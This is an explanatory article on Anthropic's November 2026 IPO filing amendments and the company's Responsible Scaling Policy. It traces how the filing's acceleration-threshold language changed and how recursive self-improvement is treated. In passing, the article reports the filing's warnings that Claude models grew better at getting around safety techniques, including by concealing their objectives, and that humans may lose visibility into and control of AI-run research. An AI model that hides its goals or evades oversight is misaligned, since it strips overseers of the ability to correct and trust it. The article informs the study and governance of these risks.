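# What Anthropic's November 2026 IPO amendment says about AI building its successors, and how it relates to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy

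## What did Anthropic file, and what is a risk factor?

Anthropic is the American AI company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). US securities law required it to file a detailed description of itself for investors first. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), deals with catastrophic risks from its models. Both documents discuss how AI models now do a growing part of the work of making the next AI models.

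Anthropic states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. This legal form, unusual for a business of its size, requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers of the shares therefore have notice that profit is only one of the company's aims.

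### The S-1 and its amendments

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. The main part of the filing is the prospectus, which describes for buyers what the company does, who controls it, what it earns and owes, how it will use the money it raises, and what could go wrong. The filing also includes exhibits, such as the certificate of incorporation.

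SEC staff read the S-1 and send the company comments, which often ask for clearer or fuller disclosure. They do not judge whether the shares are a good buy or vouch for the contents, including what Anthropic says about AI and how fast its models are improving. The cover of Anthropic's amendment carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

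Nobody may buy the shares until the registration takes effect. By default that happens twenty days after filing, but Anthropic, as companies routinely do, included a paragraph on the cover that postpones the date until the SEC acts. Until then the prospectus is preliminary, and it carries the usual warning that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed".

Companies change an S-1 by filing amendments, labeled S-1/A. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a company usually files a first amendment to answer comments from SEC staff or to update its financial statements. A later amendment normally adds the price range and the number of shares, which companies leave blank until they are about to start selling. These amendments generally reprint the whole prospectus without marking the new text, so readers have to compare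 the two versions to see what changed.

### From confidential draft to first trade

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Confidential submission lets a company address the SEC staff's comments before competitors and journalists see its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced only that the draft gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

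The public S-1 followed on 26 October. In its notice of the filing, Anthropic (2026) named the exchange, Nasdaq, and the ticker symbol, ANT, but again gave no price. A company that starts with a confidential draft must make its S-1 and the earlier drafts public at least fifteen days before its roadshow, the round of presentations to large investors. Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November, the earliest date the rule allowed.

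The October version included accounts only up to 30 June, and some readers accused Anthropic of hiding its third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought it unrealistic to expect third-quarter figures by then, because 26 days is too little time to bring a quarter's accounts up to the standard of an S-1. He expected the next amendment to include them, along with the price.

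On 2 November 2026, Anthropic filed Amendment No. 1 to its IPO registration. The amendment reported third-quarter revenue of about $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The price range and share count were still blank. Rijo classes the amendment as an update of the accounts and not as a reply to the SEC, which fits the timing. But the new accounts do not explain why Anthropic also added language to the risk factors, including a statement that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In early December, outsiders could not yet tell whether SEC staff had influenced that change, because the SEC releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than twenty business days after the registration takes effect.

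Anthropic filed a second amendment on the day the roadshow opened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which draws on the SEC's filing database. In it, Anthropic (2026) filled in the missing share count and price range, proposing to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

The final terms were higher on both counts. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. The company sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million. Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* (2026) puts the total sale at $81.34 billion. Trading began on 19 November. Anthropic set the price sixteen days after the new warning about the RSP became public.

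### Risk factors

A risk factor is a passage in the prospectus that describes what could make the investment speculative or risky. SEC rules require companies to include risk factors, which start on page 27 of the amendment. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that most companies warn about competition, regulation and the economy.

A risk factor describes something that could go wrong and the damage that would follow, typically using "could" or "may" and seldom giving a probability. Companies have reason to list too many risks rather than too few, partly because a written warning can help them if shareholders later sue. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A danger's presence on the list is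 therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Wording that departs from the stock phrases, or that changes from one version to the next, is better evidence.

Anthropic's October list was unusual even by these standards. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Axios counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, against 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic's risk factors take up nearly a third of a 335-page document. Much of the list concerns money, law and politics, such as computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a court fight with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude. But Anthropic also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It told investors that its models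 had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also conceded that the models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop matching safety measures.

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Settling this requires reading the sentences about each danger rather than counting words, since Mowshowitz says most of any S-1 is repetitious boilerplate.

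### AI that helps to build AI

The danger the amendment describes is the speed of AI development. Models already help researchers finish sooner by writing code, finding bugs and running experiments, and the better models that result make the next round faster still. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. It was well under way at Anthropic by the summer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the October S-1, Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

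Recursive self-improvement is a later stage of the same trend, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. On 4 June, three days after submitting the draft S-1, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* (2026), which has a timeline of how the company's own work has changed. In 2021 people wrote the code themselves. Later, chatbots supplied snippets, then agents could edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents ran code and handed hours of work to other agents. The last stage, dated "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves. Scientific American reported that critics were unconvinced that this stage is close.

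Acceleration and recursive self-improvement are different, though easily confused. Acceleration means faster research. A laboratory could double its speed while people still choose every research direction and approve every training run. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the work of building its successors. In principle, a laboratory could hand that work over to AI without getting much faster, though few people expect that.

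Mowshowitz reads the October S-1 to mean that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. This is one critic's summary of a very long document. If it is right, Anthropic told investors in one chapter that this development is a danger and in another that the company needs it to succeed.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

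The RSP treats the same development as a safety problem. Anthropic writes and revises this voluntary policy, and judges for itself whether its models have reached the capability thresholds in it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The thresholds are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which Anthropic has said it will do more about a risk. They cover abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic reaches another threshold when AI has sped up AI progress itself to roughly twice the earlier pace.

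In a risk factor, a company can warn for years that something "could" happen without being wrong. A threshold is supposed to be either met or not met, and meeting it has consequences. In the amendment's risk factors, Anthropic told investors how close it was to a threshold in its own safety policy. The company has now described the same development twice, once for the people buying its shares and once for the people worried about its models, which raises the question of whether the two descriptions agree.

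## What did the November amendment change?

Most of Anthropic's changes on 2 November were financial. According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program. It also filled in a total it had left blank in October, about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The governance structure and customer counts did not change.

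The company also edited the cover. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to authorize a special class of employee shares "upon the completion" of the offering. A week later, it changed the timing to just before completion. Lawyers make dozens of edits like this between drafts. The amendment adds only a few sentences about AI, but they change what Anthropic told investors about its own position.

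Several readers found those sentences within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced one paragraph of the risk factors through the versions of 26 October, 2 November and 10 November. A Chinese news report of 3 November covered more of the amendment and gave page numbers for the new passages. A shorter Chinese report from the same day, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, supports the longer report's account of the threshold and human oversight.

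### What the October text already warned of

Press accounts of the November amendment describe a stronger warning that AI could significantly accelerate the development of its own successors and outpace the safeguards. The accounts paraphrase the warning, so it is hard to say how much of it is new. But the October S-1 already mentioned both faster development and safeguards falling behind.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) covered the October version the day after Anthropic filed it. In that version, Anthropic warned that if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, there could be more safety incidents and regulators could intervene. It also warned that systems could become "capable of taking consequential actions with less human oversight" and cause large-scale harm before anyone stepped in.

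The October S-1 also listed recursive self-improvement as a risk. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the S-1 published on 27 October, counted nine risk factors about safety. Six concerned the AI itself, including its use in weapons development and cyberattacks, its autonomous behavior, and recursive self-improvement. According to Huxiu, Anthropic also named the RSP in October as one way it would manage these risks.

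An investor who read only the October S-1 would therefore have known that Anthropic's models might improve themselves and that its safety measures might not keep up, but not how close Anthropic thought it was to the RSP's acceleration threshold.

### Three versions of one passage

Anthropic revised the passage about acceleration twice in fifteen days. The table follows the quotations in Zinner and Rijo.

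| Subject | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | Anthropic adds that it has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | The admission stays |
| The acceleration threshold | No statement that Anthropic is close to it | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | Anthropic has "met this threshold" |
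| Grounds | None | Internal estimates and expectations for future models | Expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress |
| Current models | No statement about the threshold | Anthropic has "not designated any" as exceeding it | Anthropic drops the sentence |

In October, Anthropic said that its research could speed up significantly and that it might find out only later. In the November amendment, it told investors on page 29 that this had happened at least once. The passage Zinner quotes does not give a date or a cause for the missed acceleration. If Anthropic has been late to notice before, its statement that it has not yet seen the threshold crossed in its current models is less reassuring.

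Anthropic wrote in the later text that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which partly explains why a company might not notice that its own research had sped up. To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic has to test finished models and plot their scores over time. One good model could be a fluke, so it takes several models to show a change in the trend. By then, the research behind those models is months old. Zinner points out that a company that waits for the trend to change will make its safety decision after the work that the decision was supposed to govern.

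On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", roughly a doubling of the pace. This was a forecast, and in the same passage Anthropic said that no current model exceeded the threshold and, according to 杨, that it was still assessing the data. The statements are compatible, but either could mislead on its own. Someone who read only the forecast might think the company was about to reach the threshold, and someone who read only the statement about current models might think nothing had happened yet.

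Eight days later, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It was still assessing the underlying data and working out what meeting the threshold would imply, and it promised further reports. Anthropic therefore reached its conclusion before it had finished studying the data, which makes sense because the determination rested on a forecast.

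The missing sentence about current models does not mean Anthropic had decided that one of its existing models exceeded the threshold. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report released with the model), Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

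It is unclear why Anthropic changed its mind between 2 and 10 November. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had spent months studying acceleration inside the company, published its findings on 5 November. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued from those findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Either publication might have prompted the change, or Anthropic might have been finishing an internal assessment already under way when it wrote "imminently".

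As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its RSP page, although Anthropic had said in the system card that it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. Someone who read only the company's safety publications, and not its securities filings, could easily have missed it. The prospectus also omits most of what a reader would need to check the forecast: which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when.

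Zinner also quotes a warning from the 10 November text that as Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people might struggle to understand or control them. This is a different problem from noticing acceleration late, because a company could measure its speed perfectly and still not understand how its models produced a result. Zinner does not trace the warning through earlier versions, so it is unclear whether it was new in November.

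### Human review and human oversight

Two more additions of 2 November concern who makes decisions when Claude does much of the research. According to the Chinese report with page numbers, Anthropic said on page 31 that it might change the RSP to require human review of certain research decisions. 杨 describes the same idea less specifically, as a policy update under consideration that would preserve human control.

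The other addition, on page 188, is about Claude building frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. In the page-by-page account, Anthropic says it will not have Claude design such models without human oversight and understanding. 杨 reports a weaker statement, that even if it became technically possible, Anthropic has *no plan* to let Claude design and build later frontier models fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding. The difference matters because a company can change its plans without breaking a promise. Both accounts are in Chinese and the original is in English, so the stronger wording may come from translation. "No plan" is the safer reading because it attributes a weaker commitment to Anthropic.

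The possible policy change appears on page 31, among the risk factors, which end around page 120. The statement about Claude designing models appears on page 188, in a part of the prospectus where Anthropic describes itself. An investor could read the policy change as a possible burden on the business, since a required human review takes time. On page 188, the same concern with human control reads more like a description of how Anthropic intends to work.

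Neither addition rules out heavy use of AI in research. A person can oversee a project in which Claude writes all the code, proposes the experiments and analyzes the results. Whether these statements constrain anything depends on how much that person must understand and which decisions would need review.

### More code, and what it measures

The Chinese report with page numbers also gives three figures from the amendment on how much Anthropic uses its own models:

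- Claude writes over 90% of the company's code.
- Each engineer produces 45 times as much code as the 2024 average. The October figure was 35.
- Internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold from January to September, valued at list prices.

The increase from 35 to 45 probably comes from a later cut-off date, which Anthropic also used for its accounts. It does not mean that engineers became nearly 30% more productive in the week between the filings. In June, Fortune reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, citing the essay *When AI builds itself* by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. If all three figures measure the same thing, output per engineer more than quadrupled between the June essay and the October S-1. The baselines are similar, but Anthropic may have counted different kinds of code.

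The figures may not all count the same code. If an engineer now produces 45 times the 2024 average and Claude writes exactly 90% of it, the engineer writes the other 10% by hand, which is four and a half times the average engineer's entire output in 2024. An increase that large seems unlikely. If engineers wrote only as much by hand as the 2024 average, they would write one line in 45, and Claude's share would be about 98%. So either "over 90%" considerably understates Claude's share or the two figures cover different code.

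The usage figure is the most dramatic of the three. It grew 250-fold in eight months, which means it doubled roughly every month. It measures how much Claude the company uses, but it is little evidence of what the company gets from that use. Because the use is valued at list prices, the prices an outside customer would pay, the figure would rise if staff moved from a cheap model to an expensive one, even if they gave it the same amount of work. The figure also doesn't measure Anthropic's spending, since the company does not pay itself list price.

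Lines of code have a similar problem. When an agent can write in minutes what would take a person a day, people ask for code that wouldn't have been worth a day's work, such as test scripts, one-off charts and three versions of the same tool. Much of this is useful, but the average line is worth less than it used to be. Agents may also write longer programs than a careful engineer would, and deleting unnecessary lines can be more useful than adding them.

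Even if every line were as valuable as before, writing code is only one step in research. Somebody also has to choose a question, wait for the experiment to run and work out what the result means. If writing code took up half of a project's time and Claude reduced that time to zero, the project would go twice as fast, not 45 times as fast.

Cotra illustrates the point for research as a whole with a simple model, in which an AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI research assistants improve the algorithms but do not make the stock of chips grow faster. To double the overall rate of progress, they must therefore make the algorithms improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

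Improving the algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement follows this rule:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing power, four times the labor gives only twice the pace. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three for the speedup in algorithms, and squares it to get about four to nine for the speedup in labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, which raises the estimate to about ten. By that estimate, for AI to double the pace of progress, it has to let Anthropic's researchers do about ten days' work in a day.

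If 45 times as much code meant 45 times as much research labor, the same model would imply that algorithms improve about 6.7 times as fast (the square root of 45) and that overall progress is roughly four to five times as fast. Based on METR's findings, Cotra estimates that the actual speedup is about two times. Running out of easy ideas could explain part of the gap, but the more natural explanation is that 45 times as much code represents far less than 45 times as much work. Anthropic's staff seem to agree, since they informally report a boost of about 12 times from internal models.

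The model is rough, and Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain. It also cannot confirm that progress has doubled, because the calculation assumes it. But it does show why 45 times as much code does not imply anything like 45 times as much progress. The usage figures are good evidence that Anthropic has changed how it works, but the acceleration threshold depends on how fast its AI models improve.

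### The business case for "closing the loop"

Anthropic had already stated in its October S-1 that it wants AI to help build its successors, so the November amendment did not introduce the idea. On 28 October, five days before the amendment, Mowshowitz summed up the plan as closing the loop or losing to rivals.

The argument for such a plan is that if one company starts the feedback loop and another does not, the gap between them grows with each round, and the slower company ends up selling an inferior product to customers who can switch. On this view, a frontier company that stays out of the race will lose market share.

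Much of the amendment's vocabulary, including "closing the loop", is from *When AI builds itself*. Fortune reported that Favaro and Clark described recursive self-improvement there as where things were heading. Anthropic published the essay the same week it submitted its confidential draft S-1, so it was preparing both texts at around the same time. The amendment's new language about AI speeding up its own development continues a case Anthropic had been making in public since June, though the resemblance does not prove that anyone copied sentences from one text to the other.

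Part of the essay fits awkwardly with a business plan, because Anthropic was, according to Fortune, urging an industrywide pause in AI development while it prepared to sell shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the October S-1 that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into the company on its own initiative, but would not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry did the same. This is consistent with the competitive argument, because if falling behind is fatal, a company can support a pause for everyone and still refuse to pause alone. A pause therefore depended on other companies, which Anthropic's prospectus did not bind.

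Safety aside, closing the loop might be necessary for Anthropic to keep up with its rivals and still not be enough to make it profitable. 杨 reports a worry that faster research will also make AI cheaper to run and drive prices down, so the companies that build the models may not keep much of the value they create. Anthropic would then need customers to use far more Claude just to keep its revenue steady, and nobody knows whether demand will grow fast enough. Some people therefore advise AI companies to charge for finished solutions or results rather than by the token (a small unit of text).

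## What does the Responsible Scaling Policy say about AI that speeds up AI research?

The RSP has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could do lasting harm through sabotage. The November amendment refers to the fourth, which Anthropic calls "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Examples include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, which suits current models best and is easier to assess. Anthropic also worries that if AI research speeds up enough, every other danger in the policy could arrive very quickly.

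### The threshold in version 3.4

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can reach this threshold in either of two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, the acceleration threshold that Anthropic told investors about. Anthropic considers this to have happened if all of the following are true:

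- It can "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities".
- That rate is double what it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- The rate is also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
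- As a result, a continuation of the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Because either way is enough, Anthropic could cross the threshold while all its researchers still have plenty to do.

Because the policy says "observe or expect", a forecast is enough to meet the condition. Anthropic relied on this in the 10 November determination that Zinner quotes. The policy does not limit how far ahead the forecast can extend. Read literally, a company that expected its pace to double in 2030 would already have met the condition. Presumably nobody at Anthropic reads it that way, but the text does not specify whether "expect" covers the next model or the next three years.

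The term "aggregate capabilities" is also loose. It rules out a narrow gain, such as models that suddenly improve only at chess. But Anthropic does not name a benchmark or index in the policy, or specify whether it means its own progress or the whole industry's.

Anthropic defines "double" as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. For example, if a laboratory starts with its January 2027 model and reaches a certain level of capability by the end of 2027, when the baseline rate would have taken it until the end of 2028, its rate of progress has doubled.

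In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because progress compounds, doubling that rate means an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold scaleup, twice the baseline figure, would be only about 30% faster than the baseline rate.

In the same example, if computing power still grows threefold, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress enough to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic gains in one (3 × 3 × 3). This is at the top of Cotra's range of two to three.

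### Two baselines and a cause

The two baselines guard against different mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory's models gained 15 points a year on some capability index during their best long run before AI helped much. The easy ideas have since run out, and the models would now gain only 8 points a year without AI. With AI they gain 17. AI has more than doubled the pace, so the laboratory passes the test against the expected rate. But 17 is hardly faster than 15, and the laboratory would need 30 to pass the test against its own record, so it has not met the threshold.

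Now suppose the laboratory has bought so many chips that its models would gain 25 points a year without AI, and with AI they gain 32. That is more than the 30 required based on the historical record, but far less than twice the gain without AI, which would be 50, so the laboratory again falls short. Anthropic must meet the higher of the two thresholds.

Both baselines are hard to establish. Nobody can observe 2026 without Claude, so the expected rate is always an estimate. The historical rate is easier to check because people can still test the models, but Anthropic has to decide which generations it built without "significant" help from AI, and it names no years. Its researchers were already pasting in code from chatbots before agents arrived. If the generations from that period count as built without significant help, and progress was faster then, the historical rate is higher and the threshold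 is harder to reach.

The attribution condition is milder. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The preceding sentence of the policy says the reasons must "likely" relate to automation, which is somewhat stronger, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of more computing power, because a laboratory with more chips can run more agents, and the agents can run more experiments on the chips. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers with access to a lot of confidential data still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

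The last condition explains why the cause matters. A company that doubles its pace of progress by doubling its staff several times over will eventually run out of people to hire, but if AI does the research, the next models will be better researchers and the pace may rise again. Anthropic writes that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", so the threshold is not meant for a one-time jump in speed.

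### How the threshold came to read this way

The policy has included the factor of two since October 2024. Anthropic has since changed what the factor multiplies, which other abilities count, and how to tell whether AI has reached it.

| Version | What Anthropic looks for | Baseline for doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that automates an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" | Average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year |
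| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | Unchanged |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | AI progress in 2018–2024, without a figure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI that could replace all research staff, or a doubling of progress plausibly due to automation | Pace expected without significant AI help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two routes | That pace and the fastest sustained pace observed without such help |

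The first RSP, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, but none for AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). It reasoned that AI that advances AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaces the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks, and could also be an early sign that AI will automate research in other fields.

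Version 2.0 had the most measurable definition of acceleration that Anthropic has published. It used effective compute, which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. AI would reach the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected a thousandfold increase in a single year for the world's most capable model.

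Anthropic labeled the factor of 3 an "informal estimate", so the number was less firm than it looked. Anthropic also described an ability to *cause* acceleration but proposed to measure total acceleration, whatever its cause. A year in which companies bought an extraordinary number of chips could in principle have met the threshold without any help from AI.

Version 2.0 used the same threshold for a model that could do a junior researcher's job and a model that could double the pace of the whole field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split this into two thresholds. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI R&D-5 was dramatic acceleration, still with the thousandfold figure. Anthropic said it did this to clarify which thresholds would require safeguards beyond its existing ones.

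The split tightened one requirement and loosened another. For acceleration, Anthropic now required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas in version 2.0 it had only expected to need this. For automating a junior researcher, it required the lower standard, which protects against criminals and other non-state attackers, plus an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

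On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that no longer included AI R&D-4.

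Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps only one AI R&D threshold, which a model reaches if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Williams and Freund point out that this is a shorter wording of the old AI R&D-5 threshold. Writing in a personal capacity, they also note that Anthropic dropped the promise of an affirmative case along with AI R&D-4, although the new Risk Reports might contain some of the same analysis.

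The revised threshold was harder to reach and to measure. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does would no longer have met it. The threshold also left out effective compute and the thousandfold figure, so readers had to guess what "AI progress" meant.

They guessed differently. Anthropic explained in April that the sentence could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These readings are very different, because Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes about ten times the research labor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the first, more demanding reading and adds the example with 9 and 81.

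The April changes did more than clarify the policy, although Anthropic called them mostly clarifications. The company added the second route, in which models could replace its entire research staff, a far higher bar than replacing one junior employee. It also added the attribution condition, which closed the loophole for chip purchases. Finally, it replaced the 2018–2024 average with the rate it would expect without significant AI help. That makes sense if the old average no longer describes what people could achieve unaided, but the new rate is harder for readers to check because it depends on what would have happened in 2026 without that help, not on a historical record they can look up.

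Versions 3.2 and 3.3, which followed within two months, dealt with outside review and biological weapons and did not change this threshold. Anthropic next changed it on 8 July, in version 3.4. People discussing the policy had asked whether Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, but AI was keeping it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Under the April wording, it seemed that Anthropic would. In version 3.4, Anthropic said it would not, and added the historical baseline to make sure. It reasoned that if other forces keep offsetting the speedup from AI, progress will most likely continue at a similar pace rather than accelerate uncontrollably.

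This is a fair reading of what the threshold is for, but it depends on the other forces lasting. If a chip shortage is slowing progress and then ends, the acceleration that AI was already providing would suddenly become visible. A laboratory in that position also depends on AI for much of its research, however fast the research is moving.

In the same July revision, Anthropic changed "could lead to even greater acceleration" to "seems likely to lead". It added conditions and removed none, so the acceleration threshold became strictly harder to meet. Four months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Version 3.4 appears to have remained in force through early December 2026. Human review of research decisions, which Anthropic mentioned in the November amendment, was still only a possible revision to the policy.

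Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements, but it has not added any for AI research in its revisions since February. In a May review, METR (2026) made the related criticism that the company's February risk assessment overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

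### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's change to the promise behind all the thresholds attracted more attention than its change to this one. Version 2.0 presented the RSP as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If it could not implement the required safeguards in time, it would have to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic divided the safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. These include protecting model weights against theft by states, which had been a requirement for AI R&D-5.

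Anthropic justified this by pointing to a collective action problem. The total risk from all AI developers is what matters to society. If one careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

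Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it partly with an argument about incentives. As Williams and Freund summarize it, if a company must adopt ruinously expensive safeguards or pause once it declares a threshold crossed, it has a strong reason not to declare it. This incentive is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for the acceleration threshold, which depends on what would have happened without AI. Karnofsky argued that people can be more honest about risk if an honest answer does not automatically stop the company.

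He also thought binding promises were a poor fit for such a fast-changing field, because nobody knows enough to choose the right ones in advance. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals. In his view, nobody can currently reach the highest levels of security, which would protect against the best-resourced states, so a promise to reach them amounted to a promise to stop. He also did not expect governments to impose sufficient rules on everyone.

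Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), accepted a good deal of this. If Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, he was glad it said so before the time came to keep them. But he objected that it had made promises, and that people had relied on them when making important decisions. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had earlier told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind them even if they were later tempted to abandon it.

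Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

The text of the old policy partly supports both sides. A footnote said that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. The commitment was therefore conditional, but the exception applied only in response to another developer. As Mowshowitz observes, under version 3.0 Anthropic is prepared to cross a threshold before its competitors. Version 3.0 still promises a delay when Anthropic is clearly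 in the lead, but Mowshowitz discounts this because the company can rewrite that promise too.

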